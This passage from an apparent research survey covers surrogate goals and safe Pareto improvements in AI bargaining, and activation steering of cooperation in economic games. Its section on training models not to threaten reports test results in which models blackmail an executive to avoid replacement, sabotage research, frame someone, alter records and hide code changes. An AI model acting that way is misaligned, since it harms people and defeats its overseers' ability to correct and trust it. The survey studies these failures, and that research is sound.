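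Surrogate goals may also work less well when a threat affects several people. A threat to kill someone also frightens that person's relatives. If each relative has adopted a different surrogate goal, no single surrogate threat can put pressure on the whole family, so the threatener may prefer to make the original threat.

An agent that expects failed negotiations to be harmless may also demand more from the start, a moral hazard like the one insurance creates. DiGiovanni argues that others will therefore accept a safe Pareto improvement only if taking part doesn't raise the agent's demands, and describes two versions of this condition. The weaker version requires the agent to demand what it would have demanded if the other side had declined to take part. The stricter version requires it to demand what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that the other side would decline. Suppose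 an agent demands 60% of a disputed resource whether or not its counterpart takes part, but would have demanded only 50% had it known that the counterpart would decline. It meets the weaker version but not the stricter one. Researchers haven't settled which version matters.

### Opponents who have already committed

A policy of never giving in to threats works as a deterrent only if opponents know about it before they commit to a threat. Its defenders argue that a rational opponent won't threaten an agent known to refuse, because it would gain nothing. But an opponent that expected a different policy may have already committed itself, and be unable to back down by the time it learns the truth.

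DiGiovanni describes two AI systems that each bind a successor to demand 60% of something. Because verifying the other's commitment takes time, both can lock in their demands before either learns that they conflict. Each could promise to back down if the other has already made an incompatible demand, but a system that expects its rival to exploit this promise by making high demands has a reason to keep its own commitment unconditional.

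A surrogate goal has the same problem, but does less harm when it fails. If Alice has irrevocably committed to threatening advertisements, Bob's agent is in the same position as it would have been without the goal, whereas an agent that never gives in will suffer the harm. People who work on surrogate goals therefore care a lot about timing, and DiGiovanni writes that the goals arguably work only if the agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments.

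Renegotiation is a response to threats that leaves the incompatible demands in place. Suppose system A demands 50% of the influence over a successor's values, while B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. Each can add a clause to its strategy under which, if the other side has a similar clause and they still fail to agree, both will attempt a takeover without using doomsday devices. They still fight, but with less destruction. DiGiovanni and colleagues previously identified conditions under which each side would prefer to accept such an arrangement. They assumed that the parties commit independently and can verify how the other's commitment would have responded to different commitments. The agenda's aim is to find out which of these assumptions are necessary.

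### Building 101 threats

Oesterheld and colleagues ran what they believe to be the first experiments on surrogate goals. They studied how to make a language model respond to a threat to burn money as it would to an ordinary threat. They didn't try to settle whether giving in was wise.

GPT-4 wrote 101 scenarios, which the researchers then filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo presses a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, ScamCo threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn as much of its own money as the rumours would cost the restaurant. Every scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, something like spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas.

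The researchers first had to adjust the models' ordinary behaviour. Some models seemed inclined to refuse every threat, which would have made it trivial for them to treat all threats alike. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. The researchers therefore told the models to give in to highly effective threats and ignore silly ones, and gave them examples of both.

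For each scenario, the test compared p, the original model's chance of giving in to the ordinary threat, with q, the modified model's chance of giving in to the surrogate threat. The score was the average of (q − p)² over all scenarios. Comparing scenario by scenario is important because a model could give in to one half of the threats before the change and the other half after it, so that its overall rate stayed the same even though it failed in every scenario.

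The researchers estimated each probability from 20 sampled answers, so chance alone would make two identical models look different. If both models give in half the time, the expected squared difference between their sample averages is 2 × 0.25 ÷ 20 = 0.025, equivalent to a gap of about 16 percentage points. They subtracted an estimate of this sampling noise from each score, so the corrected score can fall below zero when the real difference is very small. A true score of 0.001 corresponds to a typical gap of about 3 percentage points.

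### Four ways to give a model a surrogate goal

| Method | How the model handles a threat to burn money |
|---|---|
| **Simple prompt** | The prompt explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt this one |
| **End-to-end fine-tuning** | The model answers directly, after training on surrogate threats paired with responses to ordinary ones |
| **Three steps** | The model detects the surrogate threat, rewrites it as an ordinary threat, then answers the rewritten version |
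| **Three steps with trained translation** | The same, except that a fine-tuned model does the rewriting |

In the three-step methods, each step takes place in a separate conversation. When the model decides whether to give in, its input contains only a story about rumours or advertisements, with no mention of burned money or surrogate goals. If detection and translation are perfect, its response must therefore match its usual behaviour. If all three steps took place in one conversation, the earlier steps would show that nothing bad could happen to the user, and the model might refuse for that reason. The simple prompt carries the same risk.

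The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 end to end through OpenAI's public service in April 2024, two years before the paper appeared. They took their training targets from models' responses to threats, whereas Lu and colleagues used a utility function. The simplest variant trained GPT-3.5 to respond to each surrogate threat as it had responded to the matching ordinary threat. A second variant used GPT-4's responses to ordinary threats instead. In a third, GPT-4 read an explanation of surrogate goals and responded to the surrogate threats directly, so only this variant's training data contained reasoning about surrogate goals.

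GPT-4 gave in at a different rate from GPT-3.5, so in the second and third variants the team discarded surplus answers of either kind until the rates were roughly the same. For example, if GPT-3.5 gave in 20% of the time and GPT-4 produced five concessions and five refusals, they would keep all five refusals and one concession. They also trained the models to respond to ordinary threats as before and to refuse pointless ones. Each training run used 69 scenarios and left 32 for testing. All the training answers included written reasoning because training on bare yes-or-no answers worked poorly.

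### Results on surrogate threats

Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour most closely, the three-step method was a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. Training the translation step separately didn't change the overall results. Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged, while the simple prompt altered them considerably.

We can conclude little from the gap between the two best methods, because the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, while the good three-step results come from other models. GPT-3.5 often refused to translate threats, so the three-step method produced answers for just 55 of the 101 scenarios with that model.

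The simple prompt was also at an unusual disadvantage because its instructions conflicted. It told the model to ignore silly threats, and one of its examples was an agent threatening to waste its own resources on useless actions, which is very close to burning money. The model had to follow this instruction and the surrogate goal at once. The three-step method avoided the conflict because the threat was an ordinary one by the last step. A simple prompt without the conflict might do better, especially with a current model.

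GPT-3.5 learned better from its own answers than from GPT-4's, both on surrogate threats and on the other measures. This is surprising because developers often improve small models by training them on the output of stronger ones. But the aim here was to preserve the model's own decisions in a new situation, and GPT-4's answers used a different style of reasoning even after the team had matched the proportions. When trained on its own answers, GPT-3.5 needed no explanation of surrogate goals in the prompt during training or testing. This variant is therefore the best candidate among the four methods for what this report calls a disposition. The three-step method puts the surrogate goal in the surrounding software, so the model doesn't keep the goal if someone removes that software.

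The 32 test scenarios were new stories of the same kind as the training scenarios. To test a larger change, the researchers trained another model only on scenarios tagged as ones in which carrying out the ordinary threat would be immoral, then tested it on those without the tag. There happened to be 69 tagged scenarios and 32 untagged ones. This model learned from GPT-4's answers, the weaker source of training data. Oesterheld and colleagues draw no separate conclusion from this test when they discuss their results. Even a perfect score would show only that the training carries over to different stories, because every surrogate threat in both groups involved burning money and every response was either to give in or to refuse. A test with a different surrogate, such as Baumann's platinum sphere, would show whether a model had learned the general idea.

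### Side effects

An agent that tried to stop money from burning in every situation might spend its owner's money campaigning against artists who burn banknotes in protest. To look for this problem, Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 1,216 scenarios in which the agent could stop money from burning but nobody was making a threat. Some were deliberately tricky, such as one in which a bush fire "threatens" a house with cash inside. The table shows roughly how much each method changed the probability that a model would act to save the money.

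| Method | Typical change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Three steps | 1–5, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | A little over 5 |
| Fine-tuning | About 9 |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | More than 10 |

The three-step method does well because it acts only when its first step detects a surrogate threat. This resembles Baumann's suggestion of a dormant goal that only a threat can activate. The 9-point figure for fine-tuning may overstate the effect of training, because it comes from models that also had the simple prompt. Because the differences are squared, these figures also don't show whether the agents became more or less inclined to save money from fires.

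The other side effects of fine-tuning and the three-step method were mostly small. Neither made the models generally more likely to give in to pointless threats, and they had at most a slight effect on scores in tests of general knowledge, mathematics and coding. The simple prompt's side effects varied by model. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, did much worse on some of these tests, apparently because it refused more questions. GPT-4 scored about as well as before but became far less likely to say whether it agreed with statements about goals and values.

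Nobody in these experiments was trying to extract anything. A real threatener could argue, invent a threat halfway between the two types, or not believe that the agent has the surrogate goal. An agent might also have more than two options. For example, if it can answer negative advertisements with positive ones, it is not obvious what the equivalent response to burned money would be. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that the right behaviour is often unclear in such cases. They suggest instead measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat. That would come closer to testing the theory, because a surrogate goal should leave this amount unchanged.

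### The Center on Long-Term Risk's plans

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which funded part of this work, published its agenda on safe Pareto improvements in April 2026. DiGiovanni, who leads the work, expects advanced AI systems to adopt them by default. The worry is that people or early AI systems will make this impossible first. For example, developers might forbid an AI system from changing its values without human approval. If a war had killed everyone who could approve the change, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal. Letting the system adopt surrogate goals without approval when no human can be reached would preserve the option at little risk.

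The planned tests are meant to detect clear mistakes in behaviour and reasoning. Mistakes in behaviour include recommending an irreversible commitment that rules out a safe Pareto improvement, or failing to suggest such an improvement where it would clearly help. Mistakes in reasoning include misunderstanding the definition even when given an explanation, treating contested questions as settled, and making a high-stakes decision without using the available time and tools to look for alternatives. DiGiovanni plans to start with conversations, then move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents, and later to richer simulations such as Welfare Diplomacy. DiGiovanni's later guide, *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning*, describes a workflow for these tests and roughly which failures count as unambiguous.

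The group will first try putting explanations of safe Pareto improvements in the prompt, and it may ask AI companies to include good material on the subject in their training data. It doesn't plan to push for expensive changes to training at this stage. DiGiovanni warns that an intervention meant to preserve these options could have large unwanted effects on other behaviour. This is one reason to focus on narrow errors rather than on how models bargain in general. The results with the simple prompt suggest this caution is sensible.

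By mid-2026, the group had posted a brief report on its first tests and was building a benchmark to measure how well models understand and reason about safe Pareto improvements. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* says that very limited capacity was holding the work back. The plan depends on failures in current models being informative about future systems, which DiGiovanni concedes is uncertain.

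### Training models not to make threats

All of these methods concern how the target of a threat responds. Reducing the number of threats would be better still, but there appear to be no studies that train or steer language models specifically not to make threats in bargaining. The nearest evidence comes from Anthropic's work on blackmail. In its best-known test, a model working as a company's email assistant learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. The test measures how often the model threatens to reveal the affair.

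In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of reducing misconduct in Claude Sonnet 4. They measured its average rate across three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted a similar temptation lowered the rate only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

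A smaller and quite different dataset did even better. In its examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice, so the model never practises resisting temptation itself. Training on about 3 million tokens of these conversations gave a misbehaviour rate of about 1%, the same as training on 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test. The quality of the advice was crucial, as the rate was 19% without a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles.

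Training on examples close to the test can also make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such examples, and it almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training used the broader methods. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the assistant a name other than Claude. In later simulations of workplace tasks, Anthropic found other failures, such as agents altering records and hiding changes to code.

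These results suggest that a broad understanding of why coercion is wrong transfers better than practice at refusing it. Bargaining would still need its own tests, because it is less clear-cut than blackmail, which is plainly wrong. A negotiator can legitimately warn that it will walk away or sue, and a model would have to distinguish such warnings from threats to do pointless harm. The model's owner may also want it to make threats, so it is especially important that the model resist instructions to do so.

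Researchers have also steered models towards and away from blackmail. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing 171 different emotions, and used its activations on those stories to build a vector for each emotion. Without steering, an early version of the model blackmailed in 22% of trials. According to Anthropic's summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), adding the "calm" vector lowered that rate and adding the "desperate" vector raised it. A moderate amount of the "angry" vector also increased blackmail. With a large amount, the model told the whole company about the affair instead of using it as leverage, which would look like an improvement if only threats were counted.

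## Steering cooperation by adding vectors to a model's activations

Anthropic changed how often Claude resorted to blackmail by adding emotion vectors to its activations. Other researchers have used the same technique to make models more generous or forgiving in economic games. They take the difference between a model's activations on text that shows a trait and on text that doesn't, then add it to the model's activations while it plays.

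### How to build and apply a vector

Much of this work builds on a method that Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) tested on Meta's Llama 2 in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They wrote pairs of multiple-choice prompts that were identical except for the answer letter at the end. One letter stood for an answer that showed a behaviour, such as flattering the user, and the other for an answer that showed the opposite. They recorded the model's activations at the answer letter, subtracted one prompt's activations from the other's, and averaged the differences over many pairs. Because both prompts in a pair contain the same question, the subtraction cancels most of what is unrelated to the behaviour.

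Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, used whole written responses instead of single letters. Let Pᵢ be the model's average activation at one layer over a response that shows the trait, and Nᵢ its average activation over the matching response that doesn't. With n pairs, the steering vector is

x = (1/n) × [(P₁ − N₁) + (P₂ − N₂) + … + (Pₙ − Nₙ)]

While the model writes its answer in a game, a program replaces its activation a at that layer with

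a′ = a + βx

where β is the strength (α in the earlier formula) and can be negative. Two numbers per activation are enough to show the arithmetic.

| | Generous response | Selfish response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dilemma 1** | (4, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 0) |
| **Dilemma 2** | (5, 3) | (1, 4) | (4, −1) |
| **Dilemma 3** | (3, 2) | (3, 4) | (0, −2) |
| **Average** | (4, 2) | (2, 3) | **(2, −1)** |

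Suppose the model's activation in a new game is (1, 3). With β = 2 it becomes (1, 3) + 2 × (2, −1) = (5, 1), and with β = −1 it becomes (−1, 4). Researchers measure how far an activation lies in the generous direction by multiplying it by the vector, number by number, and adding the results. This score, called the projection, is −1 before steering, 9 with β = 2 and −6 with β = −1.

At β = 1, steering shifts the activation by the average difference between the activations for selfish and generous responses. At β = 3, the shift is three times as large, perhaps taking the activation beyond any the model produces without steering, which would help explain why large coefficients garble the text.

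### Altruism in six new games

Sun and Zhang worked with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba with 28 layers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 50 moral dilemmas on topics such as charitable giving, helping coworkers and volunteering. They combined each dilemma with ten opening instructions, five for altruistic responses and five for self-interested ones, which made 500 prompts. GPT-4.1-mini rated every response for altruism from 0 to 100. Sun and Zhang used a pair of responses to compute the vector only if the altruistic one scored at least 50 and the self-interested one scored below 50. They steered at layer 20, where the effects were stable and easy to interpret.

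They tested the vector on the dictator game, the trust game, the ultimatum game, a one-round prisoner's dilemma, an overfishing game and an apology game. In the overfishing game, two agents each decide how many fish to take from a lake, and the stock collapses if they take more than 100 in total. In the apology game, the model has cost another agent $100 and decides how much to pay in compensation.

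In the dictator game, the unsteered model gave away an average of $15 out of $100. At β = 3 it gave $55, more than half. Offers in the ultimatum game and payments in the apology game also rose, and the model cooperated more often in the prisoner's dilemma. When explaining its choices in the dictator game, the model used the word "utility" 1.5 times per response at β = −3 but 0.02 times at β = 3, where it wrote about kindness and making a difference instead.

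Steering away from altruism had a much smaller effect. Choices became slightly more selfish down to β = −2, but beyond that the model offered more money in the dictator and ultimatum games. A model that gives only $15 has little room to give less, which could explain a weak effect but not a reversal. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may not be the opposite of altruism inside the model, so subtracting altruism would not add selfishness. In their measurements without steering, instructions to be altruistic raised the projection onto the vector, while instructions to be selfish left it about where it was with no instruction. This is consistent with their suggestion, but a model that is selfish by default would produce the same result.

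Large positive or negative coefficients damaged the text. Responses became more alike, the stated reasoning stopped matching the final choice, and the model sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Sun and Zhang therefore focused on values of β between −3 and 3. Raj (2026) found in *How Far Can You Steer?* that the usable range varies with the model, the behaviour and the layer, so no single range is safe in general.

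This is a fairly demanding held-out test. The vector came from dilemmas without payoff tables, so all six games were new, whereas Lu and colleagues trained GPT-4o on one game and tested it on similar ones. But every game lasts a single round against an anonymous partner, so the results don't show whether the model reciprocates or always cooperates. An agent that gives $55 to a stranger who can't do anything in return might be just as generous to someone who had cheated it.

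### When the words change and the choices don't

The forgiveness vector comes closer to reciprocity, because forgiveness is a response to something a partner did earlier. Sun and Zhang built it the same way, from responses that emphasized second chances and responses that emphasized accountability. They tested it in eight situations. In some, the partner had previously returned nothing in a trust game or defected in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In another, the partner had taken an extra $15 from a shared pool, and the model could pay $5 to make the partner lose $15.

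Steering towards forgiveness raised GPT-4.1-mini's ratings in every game, but it made the model's choices less forgiving in the trust games, the punishment game and a partner-choice game. In the trust games, the model at high β wrote about rebuilding confidence step by step and sent a cautious amount, around $30. Without steering, it tended to write sympathetically about the partner's difficulties, mention the profit it might make, and send more.

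The altruism vector had a similar effect in the apology game, where ratings tripled between β = 0 and β = 5 but payments rose by only half. This is weaker evidence than the trust game results. Payments were capped at $100, so they could have tripled only if the unsteered model paid less than about $33, and the text was already breaking down at β = 5. In the trust games, the two measures moved in opposite directions, which a cap on payments could not cause.

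This is a serious problem for anyone who uses a language model to judge whether steering worked. The ratings alone would suggest that the steered model trusts more readily after a betrayal, when it was actually sending less money. The judge rates only the words of a response, and in this experiment it also helped to build the vector, because GPT-4.1-mini's ratings decided which responses went into it. The vector therefore points towards whatever GPT-4.1-mini rates as forgiving, and adding more of it should raise the ratings whether or not the model's choice changes. The instructions made this more likely because they told the model what its responses should emphasize and encourage, but not what to do with its money. Using a different judge would remove the circularity, but that judge would still be rating only the words.

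Choices are also an imperfect measure. Money sent in a trust game is partly an investment, so a model that stops pursuing profit may send less even if it has become more forgiving. In the partner game, one candidate had returned a fair share in eight of its last ten games and the other in two, so picking the second would be forgiving but unwise. Experimenters need to work out what a forgiving player would do in each game, as well as record the model's choice.

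### Expectations of other players

Cooperation often depends on what a player expects from others. Sun and Zhang therefore built separate vectors for expecting others to be altruistic and expecting them to forgive. They rewrote the games so that the model had to predict the other agent's behaviour, such as how much that agent would give it in a dictator game.

The expectation vectors changed these predictions more, and more reliably in the intended direction, than the vectors for the model's own altruism and forgiveness. So the model seems to represent "I am generous" and "others are generous" at least partly separately. If developers could adjust the two independently, they could build an agent that is willing to cooperate but realistic about its partner. They would also need to show that an expectation vector doesn't change the model's own generosity, which a comparison of predictions can't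 establish.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

A vector made from contrasting responses contains everything that differs between them on average, including their tone. A sparse autoencoder can break activations down into narrower parts. It is a small network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a very large set. The training penalizes errors in the rewritten activation and the total size of the features used, so most features are zero for any piece of text. Researchers label a feature by looking at the text that activates it, such as passages about sacrifice. To steer, they multiply the feature's direction by a coefficient and add it to the model's activations.

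Chojnacki (2025), in *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, tested steering in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with three small open models. For one of them, Google's Gemma-2B, he kept the 2,339 of an autoencoder's 16,384 features that responded to some part of the game prompt, and steered with each in both directions. He gave the model all 64 possible histories of three rounds, rather than having it play whole games, and measured the probability that it would defect in the fourth. The table shows averages over the 64 histories.

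| Model and feature | Steered away from the feature | Unsteered | Steered towards the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma-2B, "sacrifice"** | 69% | about 55% | 22% |
| **LLaMA3-8B, "good faith/bad faith"** | 75% | about 70% | 47% |

The good-faith feature lowered defection by about 23 percentage points compared with the unsteered model. The 28-point drop reported in the paper's summary is the gap between the two steered versions.

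These averages also allow a rough check for reciprocity. The partner defected in the third round in half of the 64 histories, so tit-for-tat would defect 50% of the time. The steered Gemma-2B defected 22% of the time on average, so even if it never defected after cooperation, it defected at most 44% of the time after a defection. Steering made it more lenient than tit-for-tat and probably easy to exploit. The 47% for LLaMA3-8B could come from a model that reciprocates well or one that chooses almost at random.

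Chojnacki picked these features out of thousands because they had large effects and fitting names, and he tested them only on this game. Features for the words "green" and "blue", which stood for cooperating and defecting, also strongly affected the model's choice, so steering may act on the labels rather than on cooperation itself. Lekeas (2026) found in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* that one model's cooperative tendency disappeared under neutral labels.

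A feature's label is not enough to predict its effect. Steering with the "trust" feature barely changed the defection rate, which was 47% in one direction and 50% in the other. The labels describe the text that activates a feature, which may differ from what the feature makes the model do. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) supports this explanation. It reports that, with a different labelling method, steering with autoencoder features performed about as well as a LoRA fine-tuning baseline, far better than earlier tests had suggested.

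### A generosity vector that works in both directions

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, combined contrasting prompts with autoencoder features. They told Llama-3.1-8B that it was either a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker in a dictator game, and changed nothing else in the prompt. The generous version gave away 49.1% of its money and the selfish one 22.1%. The researchers looked for features that differed between the two versions, and kept only those that differed in the same direction across nine pairs of prompts with other amounts, synonyms and wordings. This made it less likely that a feature would be selected because of one particular word.

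The resulting vector carried over to the ultimatum, public goods and trust games. In the trust game, the model normally invested 16.4% of its money. Adding the vector raised this to 43.2%, and subtracting it lowered it to 2.8%. So negative steering worked here, unlike in Sun and Zhang's experiment, even though the starting level was about as low. The difference may come from the model or from the method, since Zhang and colleagues built their vector from choices in a game rather than essays about dilemmas. They also read the choice directly from the model's next-token probabilities, so their measure doesn't depend on what the model writes about cooperation.

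To check that the vector didn't just change numerical answers, they applied it to three arithmetic puzzles and saw almost no effect. But being more generous meant naming a larger sum in the dictator, public goods and trust games. The vector also raised the smallest offer the model would accept in the ultimatum game, whereas a selfless player would accept less. The vector may represent fairness, or it may push the model towards larger sums of money whatever they are for. Sun and Zhang's overfishing game would help distinguish these explanations, because restraint there means naming a smaller number.

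Researchers use the word "altruism" loosely, as work on the ultimatum game shows. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) built an altruism direction for Llama-3.3-70B by treating accepted offers as altruistic and rejected ones as not. By that definition, Zhang and colleagues' generosity vector makes a model less altruistic. A purely selfish player would also count as altruistic, because it would accept every offer that pays more than rejecting.

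### Separating persona from framing

A model's generosity in a game might depend on the persona it is given or on how the prompt presents the game. Ma (2026), in *Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation*, tried to separate these influences inside Llama-3.1-8B. In each of 1,000 dictator games with a stranger, the prompt assigned the model a random sex and age, specified whether it would meet the stranger afterwards, and used either a "give" or a "take" framing. The "give" framing only let the model hand over money, while the "take" framing also let it take up to $20 from the other player.

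To get a vector for one variable, Ma averaged the activations over all games with one value and subtracted the average for the other value. Random assignment makes the other variables roughly cancel out. Ma then removed any remaining overlap between two vectors X and Y with the formula

X without Y = X − (X·Y ÷ Y·Y) × Y

where the dot means multiplying number by number and adding up. If the persona vector is (2, 2) and the framing vector is (2, 0), then X·Y and Y·Y are both 4, and (0, 2) remains. Ma compared the results with a decision vector, the difference between games in which the model gave $10 and games in which it gave nothing.

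Framing had the largest effect. The "give" framing multiplied the odds that the model gave something by about 2.9, while sex and age had no clear effect. The framing vector also pointed in almost the same direction as the decision vector. Part of this similarity may come from how Ma built the decision vector, because the "give" framing was more common among games in which the model gave $10, and Ma didn't remove that difference.

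Ma's attempt to steer the effect of sex was less successful. Of 1,891 combinations of layer and coefficient, 320 produced a statistically significant difference between female and male personas. The female persona gave more often in 315 of these, even when Ma had steered away from "female", and the size of the effect had almost no relation to the coefficient. Chance could produce much the same pattern. The female persona already gave slightly more often in the unsteered model, though the difference was not statistically significant. If that were the true difference and steering did nothing, about one rerun in five would still show a significant difference in favour of the female persona, close to the one in six Ma found, and almost none would show the reverse.

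The method itself may have caused this. Before steering, Ma kept only the part of the persona vector that lay along the decision vector, to avoid changing the model's style. For any starting variable, that part is a scaled copy of the decision vector, so adding it should raise or lower how much every persona gives without changing the gap between them.

### Learning a direction from records of play

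In the 2026 workshop paper *Steering LLMs for Multi-agent Decision-making using Representation Learning*, Huh and Mohapatra use records of agents interacting to learn what to add to a model's activations, whereas the methods above all start from a named trait. Their method looks for hidden variables that capture how the interaction unfolds and remain consistent over time, then uses them to steer the model. They tested it on γ-Bench, a suite of cooperative, competitive and mixed games, and report consistent gains in social and strategic performance with several families of open models.

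The forgiveness results make learning from moves attractive, because a record of play shows what agents did and not just how they explained it. It could also capture how players respond to each other, which one-round dilemmas can't. But a model can do better on a mixed suite of games without cooperating more, since it can raise its score in competitive games by exploiting its opponent. The results for cooperative and competitive games should therefore be examined separately.

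### Steering, fine-tuning and prompting compared

Building a steering vector takes little compute. Panickssery and colleagues built one for a 7-billion-parameter model in under five minutes on one graphics processor, whereas fine-tuning that model on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two. Piche and colleagues needed up to 48 hours per agent for reinforcement learning. But finding a good layer, feature and coefficient for steering takes additional compute, and Chojnacki's search required almost 300,000 short simulations for each model.

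Steering also requires access to a model's activations, which companies rarely give to outsiders. Lu and colleagues could fine-tune GPT-4o through OpenAI's public service, but they couldn't have added a vector to its activations. This is one reason nearly all the experiments here use small open models, though Anthropic could steer Claude because it is Anthropic's own model.

A developer can turn steering off or adjust its strength at any time without retraining. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, count this reversibility among steering's main advantages, along with modest resource needs and limited side effects, but they rate the evidence on how well difference vectors generalize as mixed. LoRA adapters can also be removed, so steering's advantage over them is mostly its adjustable strength. Easy removal is also a weakness when the goal is a cooperative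 disposition, because an owner who wants an advantage over the other party can set the steering strength β to zero or make it negative.

Developers can make steering harder to remove by writing a vector's effect into the model's weights. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) tested this on five models and found that the weight changes survived further training. The models' behaviour sometimes reverted anyway, especially when the new training discouraged the steered behaviour.

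Prompting takes fewer resources than steering and often works as well. Fan and colleagues found that worked examples with written reasoning could move the smallest offer the model would accept in the ultimatum game from roughly 10 to 40 tokens out of 100. Steering had a clearer advantage in controlling attitudes to risk. Telling the model to be "barely" risk-taking had no effect, and telling it to be "slightly" risk-taking made it extremely reckless, whereas steering could set the point at which it accepted a gamble to within about two tokens on average.

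Steering can also be combined with prompts, including prompts that oppose it. Panickssery and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B towards coordinating with other AI systems while instructing it not to. Steering raised the probability of the coordinating answer from 0.22 to 0.43. But the unsteered model also scored 0.22 without the instruction, so the instruction had no effect for steering to counteract.

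Fine-tuning has an advantage over steering for reciprocity because it can teach a model to act differently in different situations, as when Piche and colleagues' agents learned to cooperate with cooperators and punish greed. A steering vector with a fixed β changes the activations in the same way whether the partner has just cooperated or defected. The model may still respond differently in the two cases, but the vector doesn't cause that difference. A program could raise β after cooperation and lower it after defection, but then the reciprocity would come from the program rather than the model, as with the three-step method for surrogate goals.

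## Whether steering acts on incentives or on words

A steering vector can raise cooperation in a game by changing how a model weighs the two players' payoffs, or just by making the word "Cooperate" more likely as an answer. When the options are named Cooperate and Defect, we can't tell which happened from the cooperation rate. The difference matters outside games, because nobody labels the cooperative choice in a real negotiation. Training has the same weakness, since Tennant and colleagues' agents kept choosing a familiar label after its meaning had changed.

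Lekeas and the economist Giorgos Stamatopoulos looked for this problem inside four open models from 2024: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. The October 2026 version of their paper replaces several earlier measurements that came from faulty code or from sets of prompts that couldn't be reproduced.

### Three models that always cooperated

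Each model played a copy of itself for 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt named the game, told the model to maximize its own total payoff, and stated that the Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect. When the models had to answer with a single word, the three larger ones cooperated in every round of every run, while Llama-3-8B cooperated about 2% of the time.

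Step-by-step reasoning mostly ended the larger models' cooperation. The table shows how far play was from the equilibrium, on a scale from 0 (both players always defect) to 2 (both always cooperate). The last column, explained below, measures the model's internal leaning towards cooperation.

| | Distance, one-word answers | Distance, with reasoning | Final cooperation reading |
|---|---|---|---|
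| **Llama-3-8B** | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.39 |
| **Llama-3-70B** | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| **Qwen2.5-32B** | 2.00 | 0.44 | not measured |
| **Qwen2.5-72B** | 2.00 | 0.29 | 0.59 |

### Reading the answer at each layer

A language model's last step converts the final layer's activation into a probability for every next token. The logit lens applies this step to the activation after each earlier layer, which roughly shows what the model would answer if it stopped there. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos compared only the tokens for the two actions. For example, if Cooperate had a probability of 0.02 and Defect 0.03, the cooperation reading would be 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.03) = 0.4.

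Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. Defection led through layer 23, then cooperation climbed to 0.95 at layer 30, and the last layer brought it down to 0.39. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos interpret this as a "cooperative override" that suppresses the equilibrium choice and that the 8B model corrects at the last moment. The two larger models they examined this way also had a late peak, at 0.97, but ended higher. The model from which Meta made Llama-3-8B, before any training to follow instructions, peaked near 0.99 and never came down, so the tendency seems to come from ordinary text and not from training the model to be agreeable. (That comparison used the older set of prompts.)

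The readings come from prompts in which both players had already defected for 5 to 24 rounds. A reciprocator would defect there too, so the 8B model's final leaning towards defection doesn't show that it worked out the equilibrium. The lens is also approximate at early layers, because the model learned to convert activations into words only at the last layer.

The paper wrongly claims that the final readings match how the models play after reasoning. It counts Llama-3-70B's distance of 0.00 as full cooperation, but 0.00 on the paper's own scale means constant defection, so the model with the highest cooperation reading cooperated least after reasoning. The readings fit the one-word answers better, which makes sense because the lens measures the model's leaning before it has written any reasoning.

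### Setting the strength of a direction

Steering adds a fixed amount to an activation, so the result depends on where the activation started. Clamping sets the amount directly. If v is a steering vector of length 1 and h·v is the projection of activation h onto it, clamping to a value c replaces h with

h′ = h − (h·v)v + cv

The second term removes the activation's existing component along v, and the third adds the chosen one. If the projection is 3 for one prompt and −4 for another, steering with a strength of 10 gives 13 and 6, while clamping to 10 gives 10 for both.

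Lekeas and Stamatopoulos built a vector from layer 22 of Llama-3-8B and steered with it at three layers, at every position in the text. The probability of cooperating rose from 0.39 to 0.82 at a strength of +10 and fell to 0.005 at −5. But the text was already deteriorating at +10 and broke down into repetition at ±20. Clamping changed only one layer, at the position just before the model's answer, and the text stayed fluent. Across 20 values from −30 to +30, each increase in the clamped value c raised the probability of cooperating, from 0.000 to 0.925.

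This is good evidence that the vector can steer the choice, but the control experiments make it look less special. The researchers repeated the extraction on three new sets of prompts and tried three random directions. The table shows the probability of cooperating at each end of the clamping range.

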